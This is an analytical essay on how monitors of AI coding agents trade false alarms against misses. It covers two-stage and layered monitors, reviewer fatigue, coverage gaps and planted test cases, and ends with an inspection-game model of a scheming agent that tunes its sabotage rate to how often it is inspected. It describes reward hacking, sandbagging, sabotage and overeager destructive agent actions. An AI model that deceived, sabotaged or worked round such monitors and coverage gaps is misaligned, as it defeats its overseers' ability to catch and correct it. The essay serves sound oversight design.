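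The two results measure different things, so they don't conflict. Transluce estimated how many sessions contained a behaviour it had defined. OpenAI counted how many times its monitor reached a threshold that OpenAI had set, and a different threshold would have given a different count. Some of the 1,000 alerts may have been false, and the count doesn't measure how much the monitor missed.

The absence of top-level alerts is also weaker evidence than it sounds. As a rule of thumb, if an event never occurs in n independent cases, its true rate is probably below 3/n. Zero alerts in ten million cases would put the rate of the worst behaviour below about three in ten million, but only if the monitor catches all of it. If the monitor catches a tenth, the limit is ten times higher, and if it can't recognise the behaviour at all, the absence of alerts puts no limit on the rate. OpenAI reported that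 the monitor had flagged everything that employees reported independently, as well as cases they had not reported. That is reassuring about misbehaviour conspicuous enough for employees to notice.

The share of flags a reviewer sees that are real depends heavily on how often the behaviour occurs. If a monitor catches 80% of the behaviour and has a false alarm rate of 1%, 61% of its flags are real when the behaviour occurs in 1.9% of cases, but fewer than 1% are real when it occurs in one case in 10,000.

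### Catch rates without false alarm rates

Headlines about monitors usually give the fraction of bad behaviour they catch. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, from November 2026, is more useful than most such reports because it also says how many false alarms there were. In the study it covers, AI models read the logs of agents' work and caught about 98% of reward hacking, where an agent gets a good score by exploiting how its work is marked instead of doing the task. They caught 71% to 81% of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability, but all the sandbagging examples were synthetic. The monitors raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

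That is a precision of 40%, not far below the level Axelsson hoped for. Anyone whose R is above 1.5 would accept 1.5 false alarms per catch. But a team that can examine only 500 flags a week gains little from a monitor that raises 5,000, even if 2,000 of them are real.

The ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 catches also doesn't determine the false alarm rate. The 2,000 cases caught were 98% of the total, so there were about 2,040 cases. The false alarm rate was about 3% if those cases were among 100,000 logs, but about 38% if there were only 10,000 logs. A monitor with the lower rate might be useful in ordinary traffic, while one with the higher rate would flag more than a third of it.

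### Two thresholds in sequence

Anthropic has published the false alarm and miss rates for each stage of the monitor in Claude Code, which shows how the rates change when a careful check follows a quick one. It measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of the agent. It measured misses on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out of the company.

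| | False alarm rate | Misses among 52 real cases | Misses among 1,000 synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The fast stage flags 850 out of 10,000 harmless actions. The slow stage clears about 810 of these, which leaves 40 false alarms. The fast stage misses about three of the 52 real cases, and the slow stage lets through another five or six.

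The slow stage checks only what the fast stage has flagged, so the overall catch rate is the product of the two stages' catch rates. The fast stage catches 93.4% of the real cases and the slow stage keeps 89% of those, for a total of 83%. False alarm rates multiply in the same way, but the slow stage keeps only about 5% of the false alarms it receives. The fast stage therefore needs a low threshold, because the slow stage can remove most false alarms but cannot recover missed cases.

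Anthropic writes that using two stages breaks the trade-off between performance and the amount of computing required. There is still a trade-off between false alarms and misses, and the slow stage only moves the system to a different point on it.

Adding the slow stage lowers the false alarm rate by 8.1 percentage points and the catch rate by 10.4. Whether this is worthwhile depends on R and on how common dangerous actions are. The table shows how many false alarms the slow stage avoids for each catch lost.

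| Dangerous actions as a share of all actions the monitor sees | False alarms avoided per catch given up |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 77 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 780 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7,800 |

A team should add the slow stage if its R is below the figure in the right-hand column. The harm from a false alarm depends on how many others there are, which a single fixed value for each one leaves out. In Claude Code a false alarm usually causes one retry, so R for a destructive command could well be in the thousands, which would favour the fast stage alone. But a person has to take over once a session reaches twenty blocks. With a false alarm rate of 8.5%, that would happen after about 235 harmless actions, and with 0.4%, after about 5,000. An agent that has to stop every few hundred actions can't do long tasks unattended, which was the purpose of the product.

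A false alarm rate also depends on what counts as one event. Axelsson pointed out that treating ten log records as one event was a choice, and that different choices would suit different detectors and attacks. Anthropic's 0.4% is a rate per action. If a session sends 100 harmless actions to the monitor and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.996^100, or about 33%. A monitor with a false alarm rate of 10% per session could therefore be better than Anthropic's, even though 10% is the higher figure.

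### What the 52 cases can support

The miss rate of 17% is based on about nine missed actions. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30% from sampling error alone. Anthropic says the set is small because each case requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to record it. The cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a monitor to detect.

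The miss rate on the synthetic cases is a third of the rate on the real ones. Some of the difference may be due to the kind of harm, since the synthetic set contains only attempts to send data out and the real set is more varied. But the difference also fits the worry that developers who test on made-up attacks will overrate their monitors, since real overeager actions tend to look like reasonable steps.

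In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified that the agent was about to delete something or overwrite shared work. But it wrongly classified the action as approved by the user, who had said something vaguer or had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This suggests that the remaining errors are mostly disagreements about what the user meant, and that a more sensitive setting would cause false alarms for users who had wanted exactly what the agent did.

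A monitor's input also affects the balance between missed cases and false alarms. This monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. When Anthropic added the explanations and the results of earlier actions, the monitor did worse on the overeager cases. When Anthropic removed the user's messages and left only the actions, the monitor missed the least, but it also blocked things that users had plainly requested. The team that chooses a monitor's input is therefore partly setting the false alarm ratio, whether or not it means to.

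Anthropic tuned the monitor to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had examples of those. It had no real examples of an agent pursuing its own goal, so the 17% is not a miss rate for scheming. Without such examples, nobody can measure how often a monitor misses scheming.

### Why a harder test gives different figures

Most of what Anthropic's employees ask of an agent is presumably easy to judge. Outside testers who give the same monitor deliberately ambiguous tasks, with clear requests but unclear limits, should expect very different error rates, and both sets of figures could be correct.

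Suppose 2% of harmless actions in everyday work are ambiguous, and the monitor wrongly blocks 15% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Its overall false alarm rate is 0.4%, the same as Anthropic's. On a test with only ambiguous tasks, the rate would be 15%. The miss rate can also depend on the share of ambiguous tasks, because the monitor is most likely to wrongly treat an action as authorized when the user's request is vague.

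Ambiguous tasks also make errors harder to count, because testers first have to decide what the imaginary user had authorised. If a user asks an agent to clear out old files, and the monitor doesn't flag it for deleting some that are a week old, one tester might record a missed violation and another a correct decision to leave the agent alone. A refusal by an employee who was present at the time is firmer evidence, but it is available only for cases that reached an employee.

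Everyday traffic better indicates how often a monitor will interrupt people, while the ambiguous test better indicates how it will behave when a lot depends on a doubtful instruction. A deployer whose agents work on shared infrastructure should probably give the ambiguous test more weight. Anthropic itself advises against replacing careful human review with the monitor on high-stakes infrastructure.

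### Layers, and a random look at the rest

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer sequence of checks on traffic inside the company. It starts with activation probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity rather than its words. Next come a reviewer model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People then respond to the findings.

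The arithmetic for Claude Code's two stages applies to any system in which each layer sees only what the previous one passes on. Suppose each of four layers passes on 90% of the real cases it receives and 10% of the false alarms. Together they have a false alarm rate of one in 10,000, which is very low but still ten times what Axelsson's office needed. They also miss 34% of the real cases. A company that reports only its last layer's performance would leave out most of those misses.

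Layered monitors can make up for each other's weaknesses if they read different material. Anthropic notes that a monitor of actions can catch a model that hides its reasoning, while a monitor of reasoning can catch a harmful plan made of innocent-looking actions. Monitors of reasoning may be getting less reliable. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its earlier models, and warned that further declines of that size would significantly reduce its confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. An error rate measured on one model may therefore not hold for its successor, even if the monitor and threshold stay the same.

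OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, has people try to defeat it, and audits current internal traffic. The recorded incidents and simulated attacks cover only behavior that somebody has noticed or thought of. The audits include random samples of activity that no layer of the system had flagged, which can reveal misses that nobody anticipated.

Random sampling is the most direct way to estimate a miss rate, but it takes a lot of work when sabotage is rare. The company in the earlier example runs 100,000 sessions a day, ten of them containing sabotage. At setting B its monitor catches seven, leaving three among roughly 99,900 unflagged sessions. If reviewers open 1,000 of these at random, there is about a 3% chance that they open even one of the three.

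Suppose reviewers have opened 3,000 unflagged sessions and found no sabotage. By a common rule of thumb, the rate of missed sabotage is probably below one in 1,000. But a rate of one in 1,000 would still mean about 100 acts missed a day and seven caught, a miss rate of 93%. The reviewers would need about 100,000 clean sessions to say with any confidence that the monitor misses no more than three acts a day. The method works well for more common behaviour. If 2% of unflagged sessions contained severe overselling, a sample of 1,000 would include about 20 cases, enough for a rough estimate.

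A company can learn more from the same number of reviews by sampling more heavily from sessions that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. If reviewers open one in ten of those sessions and one in 100 of the lower-scoring ones, each act of sabotage they find counts as ten in the first group and 100 in the second when they estimate the total. They can't skip the lower-scoring sessions, because the company most needs to know about sabotage that the monitor scores as ordinary work.

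All of this assumes that reviewers can tell whether a session contains sabotage. Shenoy and colleagues' auditors wrongly flagged 31% of honest research projects. Reviewers with that error rate would report about 310 cases in a random sample of 1,000 harmless sessions, which would hide the true figure. Most coding sessions are easier to judge than whole research projects, but every session a reviewer flags still needs a second, slower examination. A company should publish how many cases that examination confirmed along with its estimate.

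### Activity that no monitor reads

A monitor can't flag activity that never reaches it, whatever its threshold. Coverage, the share of activity that reaches the monitor, is therefore as important as either error rate. It is easier to overlook because testing the monitor alone doesn't measure it.

Every monitor leaves some actions unchecked, usually for sensible reasons. Claude Code can skip checking edits inside a project's own folder because people can undo them with version control. When a user switches on automatic approval, Claude Code suspends some broad permissions the user granted earlier, which would otherwise let the commands most capable of doing damage run unchecked. Anthropic concedes that its list of such permissions is bound to be incomplete. The monitor also checks work when one agent delegates it to another, and again when the results come back.

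Suppose that a quarter of all dangerous actions happen in activity the monitor doesn't check, and that it misses 17% of the others. The system then misses 38% of dangerous actions. Relying on the fast stage alone would reduce that miss rate to 30% but produce about twenty times as many false alarms. Extending the monitor to the missing quarter, with the threshold unchanged, would reduce the miss rate from 38% to 17% if the monitor performed equally well there. The number of extra false alarms would depend on how much harmless activity the monitor also had to check, which could be a very large amount for routine edits.

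## What false alarms cost the people who review them

Even when the monitor flags sabotage, the reviewer may approve the sabotage anyway. In the worked example, every false alarm cost $50, whether it was the first of the day or the thousandth. This assumes that the company can always find someone to read one more flag, and that this person will read it as carefully as the one before. Both assumptions are optimistic, because reviewers have limited hours and considerable research suggests that people who watch for rare events get worse at noticing them.

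### How often people stop a dangerous command

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each command before running it. This was close to flagging everything, with the user as the reviewer. When Anthropic replaced these approval requests with automatic checks on several plans, it published a study of how well the requests had worked.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

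The testers refused 143 commands (13.6%), and Anthropic's monitor blocked 937 of the same set (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Monitor blocked it | Monitor allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Stopping every command that either the tester or the monitor objected to would have caught 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the monitor would therefore have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, pointed out that the monitor still let 11% through. On these figures, a person would have caught very few of those.

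The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can't fully explain why they approved dangerous commands, because even fresh testers approved about 83%. It may not explain all of the decline either. Unless the study chose the moment of the swap at random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who approved things fastest from the start.

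In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to run a single command but reject 39% of its plans. The 97% proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless and even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. It is more telling that many users avoid being asked. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written a standing permission for some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

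There are good reasons not to take the 13.6% as a general measure of human review. The testers had no code of their own to lose and were paid to get through a task. Anthropic was testing its own product, so it had an interest in the result. Its article doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the monitor refused during the study, so readers can compare their catch rates but not their false alarm rates.

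Anthropic's evidence from real use has a different weakness, which is that users chose how their sessions were checked. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic checks. But some users choose manual approval because the work is risky. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, quotes an engineer who goes back to verifying each step by hand whenever a session touches live infrastructure. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences in the work rather than in the quality of the checks.

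People did much better in an experiment by Yan (2026), reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Those who had to approve every action stopped about 60% of the overreach. They had an easier job than Anthropic's testers, with few prompts, plain-language descriptions and plenty of overreach to find. Some of the overreach was also hard to object to. Of 34 people, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

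A second group in the same experiment saw only ten prompts, because an AI model had already approved eight actions that the task required. This raised the share of prompts that concerned overreach from 39% to 70%. The second group approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt, which is the opposite of what we would expect if false alarms made people careless. The session lasted about ten minutes, which is probably too short to tire anyone, so the result isn't evidence against fatigue over a working day. But it does suggest that removing false alarms won't help reviewers who have trouble judging individual cases.

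### Rare targets are easy to miss

Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones, and psychologists have known for two decades that rare targets are harder to find. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

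Experts also miss more targets in their normal work when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of which showed a cancer, to the daily screening work of a hospital's 14 radiologists over nine months. They added the cases so slowly that cancers rose only from 0.3% to about 1% of what the radiologists read, and nobody reported noticing anything unusual. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 images in one sitting, knowing that it was a study, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers.

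The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. A difference in effort would predict the opposite gap, since the radiologists had more reason to try hard in the clinic, where they thought real patients depended on them. They also raised fewer false alarms there (20% against 27%), though that difference could be chance. This is what one would expect if a reviewer has a threshold, as a monitor does, and raises it when there is seldom anything to find.

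If reviewers of AI agents behave in the same way, lowering the monitor's threshold for flagging an act will raise their own threshold for calling it sabotage. In the worked example, about 6.5% of the flags are real at setting B and 0.9% at the more sensitive setting A. Suppose that reviewers recognise 88% of the sabotage they read at B and 70% at A, matching the radiologists' rates in the two conditions. They would then recognise 6.16 acts a day at B and 6.30 at A, a gain of 0.14 acts for 900 more false alarms. The harm per act needed to justify A would rise from $22,500 to about $320,000. This overstates the effect, since far fewer than half of B's flags are sabotage. But even a modest decline in recognition could make A useless. If the recognition rate at A falls below seven-ninths of the rate at B, reviewers will catch less sabotage in total at A, even if they read every flag.

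How rarely each kind of target appears also affects how often people miss it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players found 92% of the items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15%. A reviewer who sees careless deletions every week may be good at spotting them but still miss the first attempt to falsify a safety test.

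Some experiments have found a weaker effect or none. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that many misses are hasty responses, which people correct if they can change their answer. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare lesions, possibly because the task was fairly easy. All of this research concerns pictures, which people judge in seconds. Reading a transcript is slower and depends more on reasoning, so the effect could well differ in size. An easy precaution is to let reviewers reopen a flag they have just cleared.

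### When it is reasonable to ignore an alarm

Hospitals have the longest experience with software that interrupts busy experts. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the prescribing software may show an alert about an allergy, a dangerous combination or a wrong dose, which the doctor can override. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts.

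An override may be correct, so such figures don't prove alert fatigue, though people often cite them as proof. In the same review, the share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers a large teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists reviewed some of those overrides and made a recommendation in only 3.2% of the ones they reviewed. A company whose reviewers dismiss 95% of flags therefore can't tell from that rate whether the reviewers are careless or the monitor raises too many false alarms, since even a perfect reviewer would dismiss 99% at setting A.

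*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed the records of 112 clinicians in and around New York to find out why clinicians stop responding to alerts. The clinicians had received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. They were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders they had already received about the same patient that year. Clinicians who saw more patients were no more likely to ignore reminders, and six newly introduced reminders didn't lose their effect over time.

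These comparisons are between clinicians, so they can't show that the reminders caused the difference. But they fit the idea that people respond to how informative an alarm is likely to be. If so, a company could gain more by suppressing repeated flags about the same harmless behaviour than by reducing its reviewers' workload.

Security analysts do work that is closer to AI monitoring. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres, which watch an organisation's networks for attacks. The title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of alarms were false and that the team still had to look at them. The figure is one person's estimate, but it is close to what setting A would produce.

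An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts did not regard false positives as a serious problem. Alahmadi and colleagues trace the contradiction to the meaning of the term. Most of the alarms their analysts complained about were what one analyst called benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects what its rule describes but the activity is legitimate. One customer sold a piece of furniture whose name contained the words "drop table", which is also a command for deleting data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. Preventing those alarms required information about the customer's products, not a more accurate reading of the network traffic. Many false alarms about AI agents probably have a similar origin, since whether a deletion is sabotage can depend on an instruction or company policy that wasn't included in the monitor's input.

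Alahmadi and colleagues also describe the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A newly installed tool detected the malware and raised an alarm. Staff in Bangalore passed it on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted. Target's security staff had also disabled a feature that would have deleted the malware automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues suspect the staff had learned to distrust such alarms, which is plausible, though a single case can't establish it.

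The people who raise an alarm don't always pay for its review. One interviewee said that analysts who monitor outside customers tend to report anything doubtful to be on the safe side, which leaves the customers to deal with the false alarms. A developer that sells a monitor to deployers could have the same incentive to over-report, because a missed catastrophe would damage its reputation while the deployers pay for the reviews.

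### What 240 reviews a day can catch

The company in the worked example has 100,000 sessions a day, ten of which contain sabotage. Suppose it employs ten reviewers who spend 20 minutes on each flag. They can examine 240 flags in an eight-hour day without breaks. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that they recognise all the sabotage they read.

Setting B produces about 107 flags, so the reviewers read all of them and catch seven acts, or 70% of the sabotage. Setting A flags nine acts, but it produces about 1,009 flags in total, and the reviewers can read only 24% of them. If they pick flags at random, they catch 2.1 acts on average, or 21% of the sabotage, which is less than a third of what they catch with Setting B.

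When there are more flags than reviewers can read, and they read them in no particular order, the number of acts they catch is

number of reviews × precision.

For setting A, this is 240 × 9/1,009, or 2.1. The formula doesn't include the harm each act does. With unlimited reviewers and harm of $1 million an act, R was 20,000 and A was clearly the better choice. When reviewers are limited, extra flags help only if they contain more sabotage per flag than those already in the queue. A's queue has one act for every 111 false alarms, but the flags that A adds to B's have only one for every 450. They therefore dilute the queue and reduce the number of acts caught, however harmful the sabotage is.

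When review time is fixed, a false alarm leads to missed sabotage instead of extra wages. Each additional false alarm in A's queue reduces the number of acts caught per day by about 0.002. If an act does $1 million of harm, that comes to about $2,100 per false alarm, more than 40 times the original $50. If reviewers choose alerts at random, A does better than B only if the company can manage more than 785 reviews a day, which would take 33 reviewers instead of ten.

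The result changes if the reviewers read the highest scores first. Everything that B flags also scores above A's threshold, so they begin with those 107 flags and catch the same seven acts. They have 133 reviews left for the 902 flags that only A raises. Even if the scores don't help them pick out the real ones among these, they will find another 0.3 acts on average.

| Use of 240 reviews a day | Flags raised | Sabotage flagged | Sabotage flagged and read |
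|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A, read at random | 1,009 | 9 | 2.1 |
| Setting B, all read | 107 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Setting A, highest scores first | 1,009 | 9 | 7.3 or more |

Ranking therefore makes setting A workable, and any team with more flags than time should do it. It isn't possible with a monitor that returns only a yes or a no. The ranking should also account for the stakes, because a score measures suspicion, not harm. A flag with a 1% chance of being a million-dollar leak has an expected loss of $10,000, while one with a 20% chance of being a $2,000 deletion has an expected loss of $400, but a queue sorted by score puts the deletion first.

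In a ranked queue, the real threshold is the lowest score the reviewers reach by the end of the day, so it changes with the workload. If the company's traffic triples and it hires nobody, even setting B produces 321 flags a day, and the 81 lowest-scoring flags go unread. By not hiring, the company ends up tolerating more missed sabotage, though nobody decided that it should.

### More reviewers, human and AI

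The company could hire more reviewers, but it would need 42 to read all of A's flags. The 769 reviews beyond those in the ranked queue would cost about $38,000 a day and catch at most 1.7 more acts, or about $22,600 per act. That is close to the $22,500 in the original example, so the expected-cost rule applies again once the company can hire more reviewers.

Hiring more reviewers shortens the queue, but sabotage remains just as rare within it. The new staff could instead give each flag a second review, though the evidence that this helps is mixed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that having two people search reduced the misses caused by rarity in one experiment but not in another. Two reviewers will help less if they tend to overlook the same things.

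AI reviewers are cheaper than people and, on Anthropic's evidence, don't tire. Placing one between the monitor and the human reviewers creates the same two-stage arrangement as in Claude Code, and it is particularly useful when people can review only a limited number of flags. If an AI reviewer clears 90% of A's false alarms and wrongly clears 10% of its correct flags, about 108 flags remain. That is almost the same number as B produced, but the people who read them catch 8.1 acts instead of seven. If the company had no limit on human reviews, it would have to weigh the 0.9 acts lost against the savings, but with a limit it both saves money and catches more acts.

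Nobody reads the 900 or so flags that the AI reviewer has cleared, so its mistakes go unnoticed unless people check a sample. The reviewer may also share weaknesses with the monitor, especially if the same developer built both on similar models. Even the best AI auditor in Shenoy and colleagues' audits of AI safety research fully identified a given piece of sabotage in only about 32% of cases, compared with 17% for human auditors.

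### Planted test cases

Becker and colleagues describe a standard system for keeping airport screeners alert. It projects fictitious guns and explosives into the X-ray images of real bags, and is mandatory in many countries. A screener who spots a fake item learns at once that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls too low have to retrain.

A company could do the same with the synthetic attacks that developers use to test monitors. If 22 of the 240 daily reviews at setting A were planted cases, sabotage would rise from 0.9% to about 10% of the cases reviewers see. If reviewers picked alerts at random, they would catch 0.2 fewer real cases a day. Each reviewer would also see about 45 planted cases a month, enough for the company to notice if someone's recognition rate had fallen from 80% to 50%. No other remedy measures reviewers directly, which is why Evans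 and colleagues suggest using planted mammograms as an audit.

It is less certain whether planting targets also makes people better at finding real ones. Becker and colleagues ran a series of experiments in which students looked for a letter among similar letters. Mixing in extra trials that contained the target, with feedback afterwards, raised the detection rate on the ordinary trials (from 68% to 76% in one experiment) without adding false alarms. But when the students had to look for both a T and an O, and all the planted targets were of one kind, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested this was because they looked towards shapes that resembled the planted letter, rather than searching more thoroughly.

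Planted cases have a serious limit in AI monitoring, because the sabotage that matters most may be of a kind nobody has thought to write. A reviewer trained on planted data leaks could get faster at finding leaks without getting better at finding falsified research. Planted cases should at least vary widely, and a good score on them shouldn't reassure anyone about unfamiliar sabotage.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only short periods when targets were common and people received feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images. Companies may therefore need different remedies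 depending on whether they can afford a second reader.

### Fewer questions, with more in them

Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans and 3% of its commands, which suggests that people engage more when a question is worth answering. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because users may reject a plan when they prefer a different design, which has nothing to do with safety. Still, a plan tells the user what the agent is trying to achieve, which a command often doesn't. In 31 of the reports collected in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user had approved a prompt that gave too little information to judge, for example because it showed the command but not its effect on the files.

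Explaining the command better may not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. Sending a file to a colleague is harmless unless the agent copied customer records into it an hour earlier. A useful flag would also show that earlier step and the user's original request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners decide what to permit, suggests that prompts should also indicate whether an action can be undone. But it warns that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier. A reviewer who has to read ten pages of context may skim them.

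Asking people to decide in advance has not worked well so far. A third group in Yan's experiment began by setting standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, with a choice of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, and approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about. Yan had expected rules to strengthen control, and the participants felt as much in control as everyone else. It isn't clear why they did worse, but they may have felt that the rules had already dealt with the danger.

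Hospitals have had more success sorting alerts by importance. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied practices that screened out many unimportant alerts, and doctors there accepted 40% of the remaining 24,849. That rate is high for the field, but in a sample of overrides by the doctors who overrode alerts most often, 32% were still inappropriate. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, only single-site studies have shown that tiered alerts and similar remedies are feasible.

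Sending fewer flags to the company's ten reviewers also gives them more time for each one. At setting B, they could spend 45 minutes on a flag instead of 20 and still finish the day's 107 flags. In laboratory studies, making people wait longer before they answer has not eliminated their tendency to miss rare targets, so the extra 25 minutes are probably best spent gathering information that isn't in the transcript, such as by asking the user what they wanted or rerunning the agent's work.

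## How the ratio changes when the watched system adapts

In every calculation so far, ten of the company's 100,000 daily sessions contained sabotage, whether the company chose setting A, setting B or no monitor. A fixed rate is reasonable for careless mistakes, which an agent makes whether or not it is watched, but it may be badly wrong for scheming, because a system that covertly pursues an aim has a reason to behave differently when detection is likely.

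Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, called the mistake of treating an opponent's choices as fixed probabilities the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. Someone without an umbrella can decide whether to stay at home based on the chance of rain, which doesn't depend on what they do, but a driver deciding whether to speed faces police who also choose whether to patrol.

Suppose the company runs setting B and sabotage stops because of it. After three years without sabotage, an analyst estimates the rate at one act every thousand days. If each act does $1 million of harm, the monitor now seems to prevent only about $700 of harm a day, while its false alarms still cost $5,000 a day. Under the expected-cost rule, the company should switch the monitor off, and the sabotage would return.

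*Configuration of Detection Software* (Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2004) compared two methods for setting fraud-detection software. The decision-theoretic method applies the expected-cost rule and treats the rate of fraud as fixed. The game-theoretic method works out how users would respond to each setting and picks the one that costs the firm least after they respond. The game-theoretic setting was cheaper under most circumstances, because the decision-theoretic method frequently made the software too sensitive or not sensitive enough. The decision-theoretic method did as well or better when the two settings were close together and the firm and the users chose without seeing each other's choice.

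Decision theory's inputs are also easier to estimate. A firm can usually estimate how common fraud is, whereas game theory requires figures for what users gain from fraud and lose if caught. For scheming AI, neither set of figures exists, so convenience is a weak reason to prefer decision theory. The kind of error the monitor is meant to catch is a better guide. In *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, an earlier version of the work, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003) accepted that decision theory suits many kinds of classification software and objected to it only where hackers respond to the setting. By that test, decision theory still suits overeager agents and honest mistakes.

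Van Binsbergen and Marx (2007), in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, thought even this criticism was too harsh on decision theory. If one side moves first and the other sees the move, an analyst who lets the probability of fraud vary with the chosen setting gets the same answer as a game theorist. The mistake is holding the base rate constant, and the rest of the expected-cost calculation is still valid.

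### A simple inspection game

Suppose an agent can commit sabotage or not, and the company can inspect a session or not. The agent gains g if the sabotage goes undetected and loses L if the company catches it. An inspection detects sabotage with probability d, and the company inspects a share r of sessions. On average, sabotage then brings the agent

(1 − rd) × g − rd × L.

This is zero when

r = g / (d(g + L)).

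With g = 1, L = 9 and d = 0.8, sabotage is worthwhile for the system only if the inspection rate is below 12.5%.

The company has a similar calculation to make. An inspection costs c, and if it detects sabotage it prevents a harm of H. When a share q of sessions contains sabotage, an inspection prevents q × d × H of harm on average, so it just pays for itself when

q = c / (dH).

With a review cost of $50 and a harm of $1 million, that is one session in 16,000.

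If neither side can see what the other will do, these two rates are the only stable pair. Van Binsbergen and Marx explain why with a textbook case about a firm and a worker who might shirk. If the firm thinks shirking is more common than its break-even rate, it inspects every time. The worker then never shirks, so inspecting wastes money. The firm stops, and the worker starts shirking again. The cycle ends only when each side acts at random, at the rate that gives the other no reason to change.

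The table shows what happens to the two rates when one number changes.

| Change | Inspection rate | Sabotage rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 1 in 16,000 |
| A review costs $5 instead of $50 | 12.5% | 1 in 160,000 |
| An act does $100,000 of harm instead of $1 million | 12.5% | 1 in 1,600 |
| The agent loses 19 if caught instead of 9 | 6.25% | 1 in 16,000 |
| An inspection detects 40% of sabotage instead of 80% | 25% | 1 in 8,000 |

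Cheaper reviews lead the company to review more often at first. The extra reviews make sabotage unprofitable, so the agent cuts back until reviewing is again only just worth its cost. In the new equilibrium, the company reviews as often as before and suffers a tenth of the sabotage. A heavier penalty lets the company review half as often but leaves the sabotage rate unchanged. Tsebelis drew the general lesson that changing one player's payoffs changes what the opponent does. Spengler points out that this contradicts the economist Gary Becker's argument that severe penalties can deter crime with very little detection.

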